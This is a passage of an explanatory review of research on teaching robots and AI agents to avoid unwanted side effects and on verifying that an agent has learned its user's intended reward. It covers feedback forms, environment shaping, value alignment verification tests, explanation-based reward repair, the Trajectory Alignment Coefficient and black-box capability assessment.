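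Corrections have a different bias. If the robot is about to push the box onto the rug and the owner tells it to go left, the robot concludes that going right was also wrong, though the floor there may be bare. Corrections also cover only a narrow part of the room, because the person sees only the states on the robot's own path. The robot is most likely to visit those states, which reduces the harm, but a new policy may take it to places where nobody has corrected it.

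Approval avoids this narrowness because the agent picks states at random from the whole room. However, the person then has to judge actions out of context. Someone who doesn't know where the robot is heading may find it hard to approve or reject "Push right from this cell".

The agent can also collect penalties without a person by trying actions in a simulator. But someone has to program those penalties into the simulator, so the designer again has to guess what users mind.

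### How well it worked in simulation

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared these forms on two tasks, box-pushing and driving, with five 15-by-15 grids for each. In the driving task, a car could cross a cell slowly at a cost of 2 or fast at a cost of 1, but driving fast through a puddle splashed water. The penalty was 5 for a mild side effect and 10 for a severe one, such as splashing a pedestrian.

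Corrections needed the fewest samples, which makes sense because the agent learns about every action in a state from each one. Exact penalties and strict approval reduced side effects substantially after 500 answers. That is more than two answers for each of the 225 cells in a 15-by-15 grid, and few owners would give that many answers for one room. Demonstrations did not always reduce the penalty much, even when the agent received more of them.

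When side effects were unavoidable, strict approval did worse, for the reason the two rugs illustrate. The algorithm gives no finite slack in such cases, so the researchers set it at 15% of the expected task cost. They chose this figure because avoiding side effects on these grids, where possible, had typically required no more slack than that. The same may not hold in a crowded flat, where the way around the rug may be long or blocked.

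The feedback in these experiments came from an oracle, a simulated source that responds at once and correctly, rather than from people. The researchers warn that people are slow, make mistakes and may not find the best correction. The results therefore compare how much information each form of feedback carries under ideal conditions, but do not establish which form works best with real users. The advantage of corrections also depends on someone watching the robot constantly.

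Even with perfect answers, the method failed when the agent's description of the world lacked the relevant feature. In one test, the researchers left the type of floor out of the box-pushing agent's state and trained the penalty model only on whether the robot was pushing the box. The training data gave some pushes a penalty of 10 and others 0, with no feature to tell them apart. If a quarter of all pushes are over delicate rug, the best prediction under squared error is 2.5 for every push, so the robot has no reason to prefer one route to another of the same length. Removing puddles and pedestrians from the agent's state in the driving task had a similar effect.

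This is a serious limit, because designers usually include only features that matter for the task, and side effects come from what they left out. More feedback does not fix this. The method also cannot handle penalties on a whole trajectory that cannot be split into a sum over single actions, such as the penalty for wearing a track in the carpet.

### What users say they would tolerate

The method assumes that people mind side effects even when nobody gets hurt, and that they will help reduce them. To check this, Saisubramanian's group recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and invited 300 of them to take two surveys: one about a cleaning robot that sprays water on the wall, and one about a self-driving car that speeds through potholes or brakes hard at stop signs.

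Saisubramanian's talk reports 183 valid responses to each survey. The detailed percentages come from *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021), which analysed 180.

In the cleaning robot survey, 76.7% of respondents would tolerate the wet wall. In the car survey, 87.8% would tolerate the bumps, but only 57.2% would tolerate the hard braking. The average tolerance was close to 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 in both surveys. About half of the respondents said side effects would not change their trust in the system. Another 34.4% in the robot survey and 42.8% in the car survey said their trust might suffer if the system did not improve over time.

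These answers support the idea that the penalty depends on the user and on how severe the effect is. They are weaker evidence of how people would behave, because respondents only read about effects such as a jolt. Someone who ticks "tolerate" in a survey may switch the robot off after it wets the wall for the third time. The sample was also selective, since the researchers invited only people over 30, whom they expected to answer more carefully. According to the talk, respondents were generally willing to accept a less efficient system, such as a car that takes a longer route. This amounts to accepting slack, but a general willingness is not enough to determine whether a planner's slack should be 5% or 50%.

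### Changing the room instead of the robot

An owner can also protect her rug by covering it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call this environment shaping. It works even if the robot cannot learn, has no concept of a rug, or cannot avoid the rug.

The robot first computes its policy and shows the user a few sample trajectories. She estimates the penalty and, if it exceeds her tolerance, picks a change to the room from a given list. The best change ω has the highest utility:

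U(ω) = (penalty before the change − penalty after it) − cost of the change.

The robot then plans again in the changed room. If it can no longer complete the task within its slack, or the side effects have not decreased, the user undoes the change and tries the next one.

Suppose the robot dirties two cells of a ten-cell rug, at a penalty of 5 per dirtied cell. In the researchers' simulation, a protective sheet costs 0.2 per unit of area and removing the rug costs 0.4 per unit. The sheet therefore has a utility of 10 − 2 = 8 and removal has a utility of 10 − 4 = 6, so the owner should buy the sheet. Neither change alters the robot's route or slows it down, because its model contains no rug. Blocking off the rug area, however, might force the robot to take a longer route.

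In the survey, 74.5% of respondents were willing to lay down a sheet for the cleaning robot, and 92.5% were willing to install a pothole sensor that limits the car's speed. Roughly two thirds of those willing to use the sheet would also pay 10 dollars for it.

In the box-pushing simulation, with 24 possible changes, the user needed to see at most five trajectories to find one that prevented the side effects. Trying only three varied changes worked about as well as trying all of them. On the driving task, a search through all changes eliminated the side effects after ten trajectories, while a search limited to four changes only reduced them. Shaping also did much better than feedback, but the comparison was uneven because the feedback agent's description of the world lacked the relevant features and, in the box-pushing test, the agent also had no slack.

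Shaping scales well when many agents share an environment. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's simulations of up to 300 cars, one filled pothole helps every car that passes, whereas individual feedback would require someone to supervise each car. (*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) instead works out which agents are to blame.) But a permanent change can get in the way of another robot or a later task. The user also has to predict the robot's behaviour from a handful of runs and may lack the skill to make the change. The robot doesn't learn to avoid the side effect either, so it will dirty the next rug the owner buys.

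People can also correct a robot by moving the objects around it. When a person drags a robot arm away from a laptop, she also moves it away from the cup beside the laptop, so the robot cannot tell which object she was worried about. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) instead replays the same motion and lets the person move the objects until she finds the motion acceptable. If she moves only the laptop, the robot can infer that she was worried about the laptop.

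In their test with a cup next to the laptop, none of the models learned that only the laptop mattered when people dragged the arm to teach them. One model came close when it learned from edits to the scene, but it was given the distance between the gripper and each object as an input. Two others had to work out such relations themselves and marked far too wide an area as forbidden. The researchers made all the edits themselves and do not yet know whether ordinary users would think of moving the laptop.

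### Choosing what to ask

The 2022 experiments used one form of feedback at a time, mostly on random states or states on the robot's path. Saisubramanian's talk had listed self-monitoring for side effects as a future direction, but most later work has focused on asking people better questions. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the agent chooses both which state to ask about and what form the question takes.

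Their agent first groups states with similar features, such as "vase on carpet" and "vase on hard floor". After each round of answers it compares them with what its model had predicted. Groups where the predictions were badly wrong get more questions in the next round, and every group gets at least one. To pick the form f of the question, the agent maximises

ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε)),

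where ψ(f) is the probability that the user answers in this form and C(f) is the effort it costs her. The term with the square root favours forms that the agent has rarely received (n_f counts how often, t is the round, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero). Anand and Saisubramanian call V_f information gain, but it measures the mismatch that remains between the answers and the model after training on them. Since it stands in the denominator, the formula favours forms from which the model has learned well.

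If a user answers 80% of approval questions at a cost of 1 and 40% of requests for corrections at a cost of 4, the first term is 0.8/V for approval and 0.1/V for corrections. The agent would ask for corrections only if they left at most about an eighth as much mismatch as approval, or if it had hardly tried them yet.

The researchers tested seven forms of feedback, including rankings of two actions, approval or corrections with a note on severity, and the direction of the user's gaze. Across four simulated tasks, the adaptive agent incurred side-effect penalties similar to or lower than those of the competing methods. The best order of feedback depended on the task. Demonstrations helped more before corrections when the agent pushed a box through hazard zones, but more after corrections in a room full of vases. A designer could hardly know the best order in advance, which is a good argument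 for letting the agent adapt.

This agent reduced side effects but did worse at its task, because it adds task reward and penalty with equal weights and has no slack to limit the loss. In the vase environment, its routes had an average cost of 63.0, compared with 36.0 for an agent that ignored side effects and 54.5 for one that knew every penalty from the start. An owner who had allowed a 15% increase over the agent that ignored side effects would not have accepted this 75% increase. The study also does not establish how real users respond. It used simulated feedback except in one Atari game, where it used recorded human play and eye movements, and it assumed that the agent already knew which forms of feedback each user prefers.

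Andreea Bobu's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has since tested targeted questions on people. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from a weakness of demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes the laptop sometimes closely and sometimes at a distance. Her demonstrations don't show whether she doesn't care about the laptop or had too much else to think about.

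In their model, the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)). Here φᵢ(τ) is a feature such as closeness to the laptop, θᵢ is how much it matters to her and βᵢ is how consistently she attended to it. The probability depends on βᵢ and θᵢ only through their product, so a product of zero could mean either that she doesn't care about the feature or that she wasn't attending to it. More demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish between the two. The same problem affects the 2022 method, in which an agent compares its actions with a demonstration and assumes that the person meant everything she did.

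Merker and colleagues therefore look for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person had controlled them. A language model discards features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and requests new demonstrations that take it into account. In a study with a real robot arm, people who received this explanation gave more informative demonstrations than people who had no guidance or had only watched the robot.

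A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has the person compare trajectories instead of demonstrating the task again. The robot shows two trajectories and the person picks the one she prefers. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it believed about the neglected ones and assumes that irrelevant ones hardly matter. It then selects the pair of trajectories whose comparison should most reduce its remaining uncertainty, usually a pair that differs in the neglected feature. In simulation, this gave 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten.

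Twelve people then answered ten questions for each task. Discarding the misleading beliefs significantly improved the learned reward, as did explaining what to look at, and combining the two improved it further. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not feel that they could express themselves better and showed no clear preference for the explanations. One participant preferred to balance the features herself. The simulations partly support her preference, because an agent that asks only about the laptop learns nothing about how to weigh the laptop against keeping the cup level, and when there was only one neglected feature, the agent's performance peaked early and then declined.

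Choosing between trajectories was less physically demanding than giving demonstrations, but it may take just as much thought. Participants in the earlier study rated the physical demand of moving the arm at 31.7 on average, while choosing scored 3.8. Overall workload fell only from 24.2 to 17.4, and with 12 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

The participants in *Asking Smarter Questions* also judged by preferences they were given rather than their own. The researchers told them the four objectives, showed them examples of good behaviour and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. The study therefore tests whether people can pass on a known preference efficiently, not whether they would notice a side effect that nobody had mentioned. Like its 2022 predecessor, the method still needs the relevant feature to be among the candidates.

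Robots that ask good questions may also lead people to volunteer less feedback. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared requested and volunteered feedback from people working with robots. People gave more feedback when asked, 9.22 against 5.24 on average, without a credible difference in cognitive load. But volunteered feedback was a far better reflection of how safe they felt. One plausible reason is that people speak up when something has just bothered them, whereas requests come whether or not anything has happened.

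## Testing whether the agent learned the intended reward

Feedback on side effects helps an agent avoid harms that its designers didn't specify, but it doesn't show whether the agent learned the right goal. The robot from the flat with dark, dirty tiles may have learned to remove dirt or to scrub dark tiles, and its owner could watch it there for months without finding out which. Brown and colleagues call checking whether an agent learned the right goal "value alignment verification". The robot is aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function, and the tester wants to establish this with as few questions as possible.

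### How a question rules out rewards

Brown and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights. They also assume that the robot is rational, meaning it always picks an action that is best under its own reward. Each answer the robot gives then limits what its weights can be.

Suppose a robot's reward has only two weights, w₁ for each dirty tile it cleans and w₂ for each socket it soaks. (The numbers are invented, and the example ignores discounting.) The owner's weights are 1 and −20. The tester first has the robot choose between cleaning ten tiles and cleaning none. If it chooses the ten tiles, w₁ must be positive. She then has it choose between cleaning ten tiles while soaking one socket and doing nothing. If it chooses to do nothing, 10w₁ + w₂ must be negative. On a plane with one axis for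 each weight, each answer rules out everything on one side of a straight line. The weights consistent with both answers form a narrow wedge containing 1.6% of all directions from the origin.

The owner's weights lie in this wedge, as do the pairs 1 and −12 and 1 and −500. All three pairs lead to the same behaviour if soaking a socket never lets the robot clean more than ten extra tiles in this home. The tester therefore doesn't need to find the robot's exact reward, so a test can be much shorter than the questioning needed to learn a reward.

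In general, a cut has the form

w·(Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0,

where a is an optimal action in state s under the human's reward, b is a worse one, and Φ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of each feature if the robot takes action a and then behaves optimally for the human. There is one such inequality for every state and every pair of a good and a bad action, but many are redundant, and a program can remove those.

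The inequality has to be strict. If the robot's weights are exactly 1 and −10, the reward for ten clean tiles equals the penalty for soaking the socket, so soaking it and leaving it dry are both optimal under the robot's reward. Brown and colleagues therefore require every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward to also be optimal under the human's.

In a small environment, two questions can be enough to test whether an agent learned the intended reward. On one simulated island, a robot gains 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 point for each ordinary cell it crosses and 50 for each water cell. The tester needs to check only that the robot prefers reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary cells, and prefers crossing ordinary cells to crossing water.

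### What the robot can answer

The length of the test depends on what the robot can report. Brown and colleagues start with an "explicit human", meaning one who can write down her reward function, and compare five kinds of question.

| What the robot can report | Questions the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Its reward weights | One |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most k, the number of features |
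| Its estimates of long-run value | At most k(d + 1), where d is the largest number of states that can follow one action |
| Its choice between two trajectories | A number that grows only logarithmically with the precision required |
| Its next action and nothing else | No finite number gives certainty |

The last row matters most for commercial products, whose owners can usually see only what the machine does. Certainty is impossible because a policy may involve chance. A robot that avoids the socket nine times out of ten still has a 12% chance of avoiding it 20 times in a row.

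For such robots, Brown and colleagues tried three rules of thumb for choosing which states to ask about. The first picks critical states, where the best action's value exceeds the average action's by more than a threshold. The second picks states along trajectories that would teach a learner the human's reward, and the third picks only the states that produce the non-redundant cuts. All three tests pass every aligned robot, but they can also pass a misaligned one.

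The researchers compared the tests on random grids, with 50 misaligned robots for each. Asking for weights or for choices between trajectories produced no errors. The teaching-based test was nearly perfect, while the cut-based test used fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. The critical-state test was longer on bigger grids even when the reward was no more complicated, because it repeated the same question in different places.

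### Places the robot has not been

Each of these tests covers only one environment, so a robot that passes in the flat with dark tiles may still scrub tiles that are already clean in the flat next door. Brown and colleagues prove that two artificial environments are enough, in principle, to cover every environment with the same states and human reward.

In both worlds, the robot can either stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to either the state the human values most or the one she values least. Suppose she values a half-clean kitchen at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and allows an error of 0.05. In the first world, the gamble leads to the best state with probability 0.65, so the robot should stay. In the second world, the probability is 0.75, so it should gamble. A robot that makes both choices must value the kitchen between 0.65 and 0.75, and the same reasoning applies to every other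 state.

Brown and colleagues count this test as two questions, but the robot has to answer each one by giving its choice in every state. The tester also has to know her own value for every state and control where each action leads. A designer with a simulator might be able to do this, but someone testing a robot at home couldn't.

### A tester who cannot write down her reward

When a person's values are implicit, Brown and colleagues use a program to build the test. The program asks the person to compare pairs of trajectories and estimates her reward weights from the answers. It then drops repeated and redundant comparisons, and those in which the two trajectories' estimated values differ by less than ε. The robot passes if it makes the same choice as the person in every remaining comparison.

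The researchers tried this in a driving simulator, first with a program answering in place of a person. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 comparisons the program had answered. Collecting more than 50 comparisons barely improved accuracy.

With human preferences, accuracy was 72% at the best of many values of ε. This is a modest result, because the researchers aimed for a test set with about as many aligned as misaligned rewards, where guessing would get about half right. Raising ε at first removed unreliable questions that aligned robots failed, but beyond about 1.0 it mostly let misaligned robots pass.

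The researchers supplied the preferences themselves and also decided which rewards were truly aligned. For each reward, they looked at one optimal drive and judged whether it seemed reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified, since a reward can produce a reasonable drive and still be wrong in situations the drive never reaches. "Scrub dark tiles" would pass the same inspection in the first flat.

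A question that compares two bad trajectories can wrongly count against an agent that would avoid both. If a robot prefers a flooded kitchen to a flooded hall and its owner disagrees, the robot gets the question wrong, even if it would never flood either.

### Asking for an explanation

A failed test shows that the robot's reward is wrong but doesn't give the tester a better one. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) presents REVEALE, a framework that both checks the reward and repairs it. The agent explains its reward, and the tester judges the explanation.

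The agent begins with pairs of trajectories that someone has ranked, and gives each possible reward function R a probability according to how well it fits them. For a pair in which τ¹ ranks above τ², the fit is

e^(βR(τ¹)) / (e^(βR(τ¹)) + e^(βR(τ²))),

where R(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory and β sets how reliably the ranking follows the reward. If R gives the better trajectory 2 points more and β is 1, the fit is 0.88. Multiplying these numbers over all pairs gives P(D | R), the probability of the ranking data D under R.

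The agent then takes the most probable reward function and explains it in a test state drawn from the training data. The explanation consists of the reward in that state and a feature attribution, which is a list of numbers showing how much each feature contributes. The tester approves or rejects it. If she rejects it, the agent draws a different reward function from its distribution and explains that one too. She then ranks the two explanations by how close they are to the correct reasoning. She can also write the correct attribution herself, but this is harder.

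Finally, the agent updates its distribution with her feedback C:

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) · P(D | R) · P(R).

For rewards that are weighted sums of features, P(C | R) is 0 if R conflicts with any of her answers and the same positive number for every other R. The agent picks the reward function that is now most probable, and the tests start again. This repeats until a reward function passes every test.

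### A pedestrian with two dogs

Mahmud and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose training data show drivers stopping for a pedestrian walking dogs, but never show dogs on their own. Four reward functions fit these data equally well, but only one is the intended reward.

| Reward | Stops for | Pedestrian | Dogs | Both together | Other object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | Pedestrians, whether or not they have dogs | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
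| R₂ | Pedestrians with dogs | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| R₃ | Pedestrians or dogs | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| R₄ | Everything, including leaves and plastic bags | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The attributions for R₂ come from a later paper by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024). The other three rows are invented to complete the example.

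Suppose each reward has a probability of 1/4 and the car starts with R₂. The tester asks it to explain its reward when it meets a pedestrian with dogs. Dogs have a weight of only 0.15, while the combination of pedestrian and dogs has a weight of 0.5, so the car might not stop for a dog alone. The tester can discover this from a familiar scene, without anyone having to send a dog into the road.

She rejects the explanation, sees the one for R₃ and prefers it. The car's reward must now produce an explanation that resembles R₃'s more than R₂'s. Mahmud and colleagues measure resemblance for such rewards by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions. The explanation for R₁ has a similarity of 0.71 to R₃'s and 0.52 to R₂'s, so R₁ remains possible. R₄ also remains possible, with 0.67 against 0.60. Only R₂ is ruled out, and the other three rewards now have a probability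 of 1/3 each.

If the car proposes R₁ or R₄ next, she also rejects it. When it proposes R₃, she approves, which rules out every reward that would produce a different explanation.

### Seven rankings in theory, 64 in practice

If the weights can vary continuously, Mahmud and colleagues measure reward ambiguity by the volume that the remaining reward functions occupy. They argue that each ranking of two random explanations halves this volume on average. To remove x% of the ambiguity, the tester would then need

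k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

rankings. This gives one ranking for 50%, seven for 99% and ten for 99.9%. In the experiments, however, accuracy reached its maximum only with 64 rankings for linear rewards (weighted sums of features) and 256 for non-linear ones. If 64 rankings had each halved the volume, less than a billionth of a billionth of it would have been left.

Halving is an optimistic estimate even for random explanations. The first cut removes half of the possible directions, but once the remaining wedge is narrow, most random cuts miss it. With two weights, k random cuts leave 1/(k + 1) of the directions on average, so removing 99% takes 99 rankings. The shortfall shrinks as the number of weights grows, and with five weights, removing 99% takes about 11 rankings. A tester who chooses her questions well can remove far more with each ranking, as with the two cuts in the socket example.

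As Mahmud and colleagues caution, real explanations are not random either. They come from reward functions that already fit the training data. If those functions differ mainly in the weight they give to location, most rankings will concern location and will not determine the weight on dogs.

A small remaining volume also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. With five weights, 1% of the volume can still cover 40% of the range of every weight, because 0.4⁵ is about 0.01. The remaining weights could include some that make a car stop for dogs and others that don't. The formula does not apply to non-linear rewards. For those, the experiments used a neural network, and an explanation of the network's behaviour in one state may not hold in the next.

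### What the experiments found

Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five small simulated domains. In each, the training data did not settle something that mattered in the test environments. The table shows the agent's average reward in those environments when it learned from ranked trajectories alone, and when it also received rankings of two types of explanation. A gradient gives the change in reward if a feature increases slightly, which for a linear reward is the feature's weight. A saliency map gives the size of that change without its sign.

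| Domain | What the training data leave open | No explanations | Gradients | Saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | Whether the water is bad or the place where it always lies | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | Whether to stop for a dog alone | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | Whether to avoid lava, which never appears | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
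| AVNav | Whether good mobile coverage or a bad accident record, which tend to coincide, makes a road worse | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | Whether to go by an object's type or its colour | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Adding more trajectories was not a substitute for the explanations. The researchers varied the number of trajectories from 2 to 2,048, and accuracy in the test environments stopped improving at 128 for linear rewards and at 1,024 for non-linear ones. The extra trajectories came from the same source and contained no new situations. With rankings of gradient explanations, the agent achieved the best possible reward, or came within about 1% of it, in every domain except AVNav.

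In DogWalk, saliency maps did far worse than no explanations. The map correctly marked dogs as important, but it looked the same whether the reward was for stopping or for driving on. With five features, up to 32 combinations of positive and negative signs produce the same map, and a tester has no grounds to reject any of them. The result was equally bad when the agent received the exact saliency map of the true reward, so the problem was the form of the explanation, not the rankings. *REVEALE*, an earlier workshop paper by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, found the same failure, with −13.5 against −6.10. In WaterWorld, where the agent only had to find out which feature mattered, the missing signs did no harm.

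Even gradients left some risk. Agents trained with them still entered dangerous states in 11% of DogWalk cases, although their average reward was only 0.01 below the optimum. (These figures are hard to reconcile if each such state carries the large penalty that Mahmud and colleagues describe.)

### When the tester is wrong

The theory behind REVEALE assumes that every ranking is correct and that the tester judges similarity the same way the agent does. Mahmud and colleagues report no human participants, so the experiments don't show how often people would meet these conditions.

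The update rule for linear rewards does not allow for mistakes by the tester. Suppose she mistakenly prefers R₂'s explanation to R₃'s. R₁, R₃ and R₄ all conflict with this answer, so the car assigns them probability 0 and R₂ probability 1. If she then notices her mistake and ranks R₃ above R₂, R₂'s probability also falls to 0, and no reward function is left.

A tester who gets 95% of her rankings right has a 70% chance of making seven rankings without a mistake, but only a 4% chance of making 64. The gap between theory and practice is therefore a risk as well as an inconvenience, because a mistake in any additional ranking could permanently exclude the intended reward.

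A rule that allows for some errors would be safer. With an assumed error rate of 5%, the tester's mistake raises R₂ to 86% and leaves the other three at about 4.5% each. Her correction then brings all four back to 25%. For non-linear rewards, Mahmud and colleagues already use a rule of this kind, which penalises reward functions that conflict with the tester's answers but does not exclude them. Their 2024 paper lists guarantees for testers of limited accuracy as future work.

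The same paper says that people without expertise can easily judge explanations. This is plausible when the choice is between "stops for dogs" and "ignores dogs", but less so when it is between two lists of decimals. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that people teach an agent more efficiently if they know where its understanding of the reward is incomplete. That benefit depends on people understanding the explanation, which needs to be tested separately. The tester must also know what her own reward would look like as an attribution, so someone whose values are implicit may find it harder to rank explanations than trajectories.

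### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

A tester can also compare a reward function directly with a person's ranking of trajectories. This measures how closely the two agree instead of giving a pass or fail, which is more useful to a designer who is still adjusting the reward.

Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, proposed four such metrics and tested them in an experiment with people. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind many measurements, found two: feature alignment, the similarity between the human's and the agent's features and weights, and policy alignment, the similarity between their policies. Policies can match even when weights differ greatly. In the socket example, weights of −20 and −500 for a soaked socket lead to the same policy in that home.

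Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. For each pair of trajectories the person has ranked, they check which one earns the higher return under the reward function. The coefficient is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y₀ those that tie only for the person. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

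In one example, a safe drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. A fourth option ends in a safe drive 90% of the time and in a crash 10% of the time, so its expected return is 9 − 5 = 4. The reward function ranks this option above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked than accept a 10% risk of crashing. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Raising the crash penalty above 90 points would correct the order and bring the coefficient to 1.

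However, a reward function whose only mistake was ranking staying parked above a safe drive would also score 0.67, even though it would produce a car that never drives rather than one that risks crashing. The coefficient counts disagreements without weighting them by severity, so it can hide a serious one, as an average score can.

The coefficient is unaffected by reward differences that don't matter. Designers often add bonuses for progress of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) measures how promising state s is. Over an endless run, these bonuses cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. If all the trajectories start in the same state, the bonuses shift every return by the same amount and leave the ranking and the coefficient unchanged. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number has no effect either.

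Unlike value alignment verification, the coefficient also depends on mediocre and bad trajectories. This helps if the designer cares how the agent behaves while it is still learning, but it also means a reward function with exactly the right optimal policies can score below 1. A high score also doesn't prove alignment. For example, in the flat where only the dark tiles are dirty, "remove dirt" and "scrub dark tiles" receive the same coefficient.

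Muslimani and colleagues recommend using different kinds of trajectories. They tested how many a person would need to rank in Hungry-Thirsty, a four-by-four grid where an agent must drink before it can eat. They computed the coefficients of 54 reward functions from small sets of trajectories and compared them with the coefficients from 1,200. The average correlation was 0.83 for sets of 12 and 0.93 for sets of 25. Twelve trajectories may be enough for a rough comparison in an environment this small, but the result is little evidence of how many would be needed in a setting as complex as a city street.

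### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. All saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. With only this ranking and the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and to 95% with an added chart of the rankings. They rated the workload 3.19 on a seven-point scale without the coefficients, 1.96 with them, and 1.83 with the chart as well.

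The improvement is large for such a small group, but the task favoured the coefficient. The researchers used the task's own score, the number of steps the agent spent without hunger, both to produce the "expert" ranking and to decide which choice was right. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the worse function produced agents that avoided hunger for fewer than two of 200 steps on average, compared with about 30 to 52 for the better one. The study shows that designers can use the coefficient to spot a very bad reward function. It doesn't show whether a person's ranking would have been as reliable a guide, or how long it would take to produce one.

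A second study comes closer to real use. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. This time a person, one of the researchers, had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. All 11 could see the returns for each pair, and six also saw the coefficient after every change to the weights. Agents trained with the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of runs when participants had seen the coefficient and in 20% when they had not. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain with so few participants. The coefficient hardly shortened the work, since participants who saw it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

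### Training on the score

Because adjusting weights by hand takes so long, Muslimani and colleagues also let a program do it. The coefficient itself jumps whenever a pair changes order, so gradient-based training cannot use it. They replace it with the average of

y · tanh(α(G(τ¹) − G(τ²))),

where G is the return, y is 1 if the person preferred τ¹ and −1 if she preferred τ², and α sets how sharply the function switches between −1 and 1. As α grows, this average approaches the original coefficient.

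Unlike REVEALE's strict rule, the method can tolerate a tester's mistakes. Each pair contributes between −1 and 1, so a badly mistaken answer has limited influence. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large α, errors don't change the best reward function as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof also assumes that some reward function in the model fits all the correct preferences.

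Limiting this influence led to faster agents in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers trained reward functions for fast driving on 1,429 comparisons, which they labelled by lap time rather than by human judgement. The standard preference loss gave so much influence to comparisons the model could not fit that the weight on progress stalled at 0.5. With the new method, the weight rose to 7.0, and the agents' best laps averaged 271 seconds instead of 278.

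On the lunar lander, the program learned from all 148 of the researcher's comparisons. Its agents landed on the pad in 70% of runs, compared with 50% for the standard loss, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents trained on the game's default reward landed there in 100% of runs. Closely matching one person's comparisons was therefore not enough to recover a reward that reliably produces landings on the pad.

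Training a reward function on the coefficient also means that the coefficient is no longer a useful check on that function. A reward function fitted to 148 comparisons will tend to score well on them, however it performs elsewhere. To test it, someone has to rank new trajectories, preferably from situations where reward functions that fit the old comparisons would lead to different behaviour.

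## Asking a system what it can and cannot do

Even a robot with the right reward function can't fetch a glass from a shelf its arm can't reach, so its owner also needs to know what the robot can do, under which conditions, and with what side effects.

*User-Aligned Autonomous Capability Assessment of Black-Box AI Systems* (Verma and Srivastava, 2024) proposes an assessment module for black-box agents, whose inner workings outsiders can't inspect. The module is a program that puts an agent through a series of trials and then describes its capabilities in the user's own words. To interrogate the agent, as the researchers put it, the module gives it instructions and records what happens when it follows them, so the agent doesn't have to explain anything.

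### What goes in and what comes out

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) presents the basic version. It requires the agent, a list of the instructions the agent accepts, a simulator in which the agent can carry them out, and the user's vocabulary. The vocabulary consists of statements that are each either true or false in any situation, such as "the tank has water". Someone also has to write a small program that checks each statement in the simulator.

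A query consists of a starting situation and a list of instructions, called a plan. The answer gives the number of steps the agent completed and the situation it ended in. In one of the researchers' examples, the module gives a delivery agent a plan to load the same package into a truck twice. The agent completes one step, which leaves the package in the truck, and then stops because the package is no longer on the ground.

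The output lists the conditions and effects of each instruction. For a mopping robot, it might read, "If the tank has water, mopping makes the kitchen clean and empties the tank." The owner chooses the words at the start and reads the result at the end. She makes no judgements in between, so hundreds of queries take none of her time.

### How one query removes 45 descriptions

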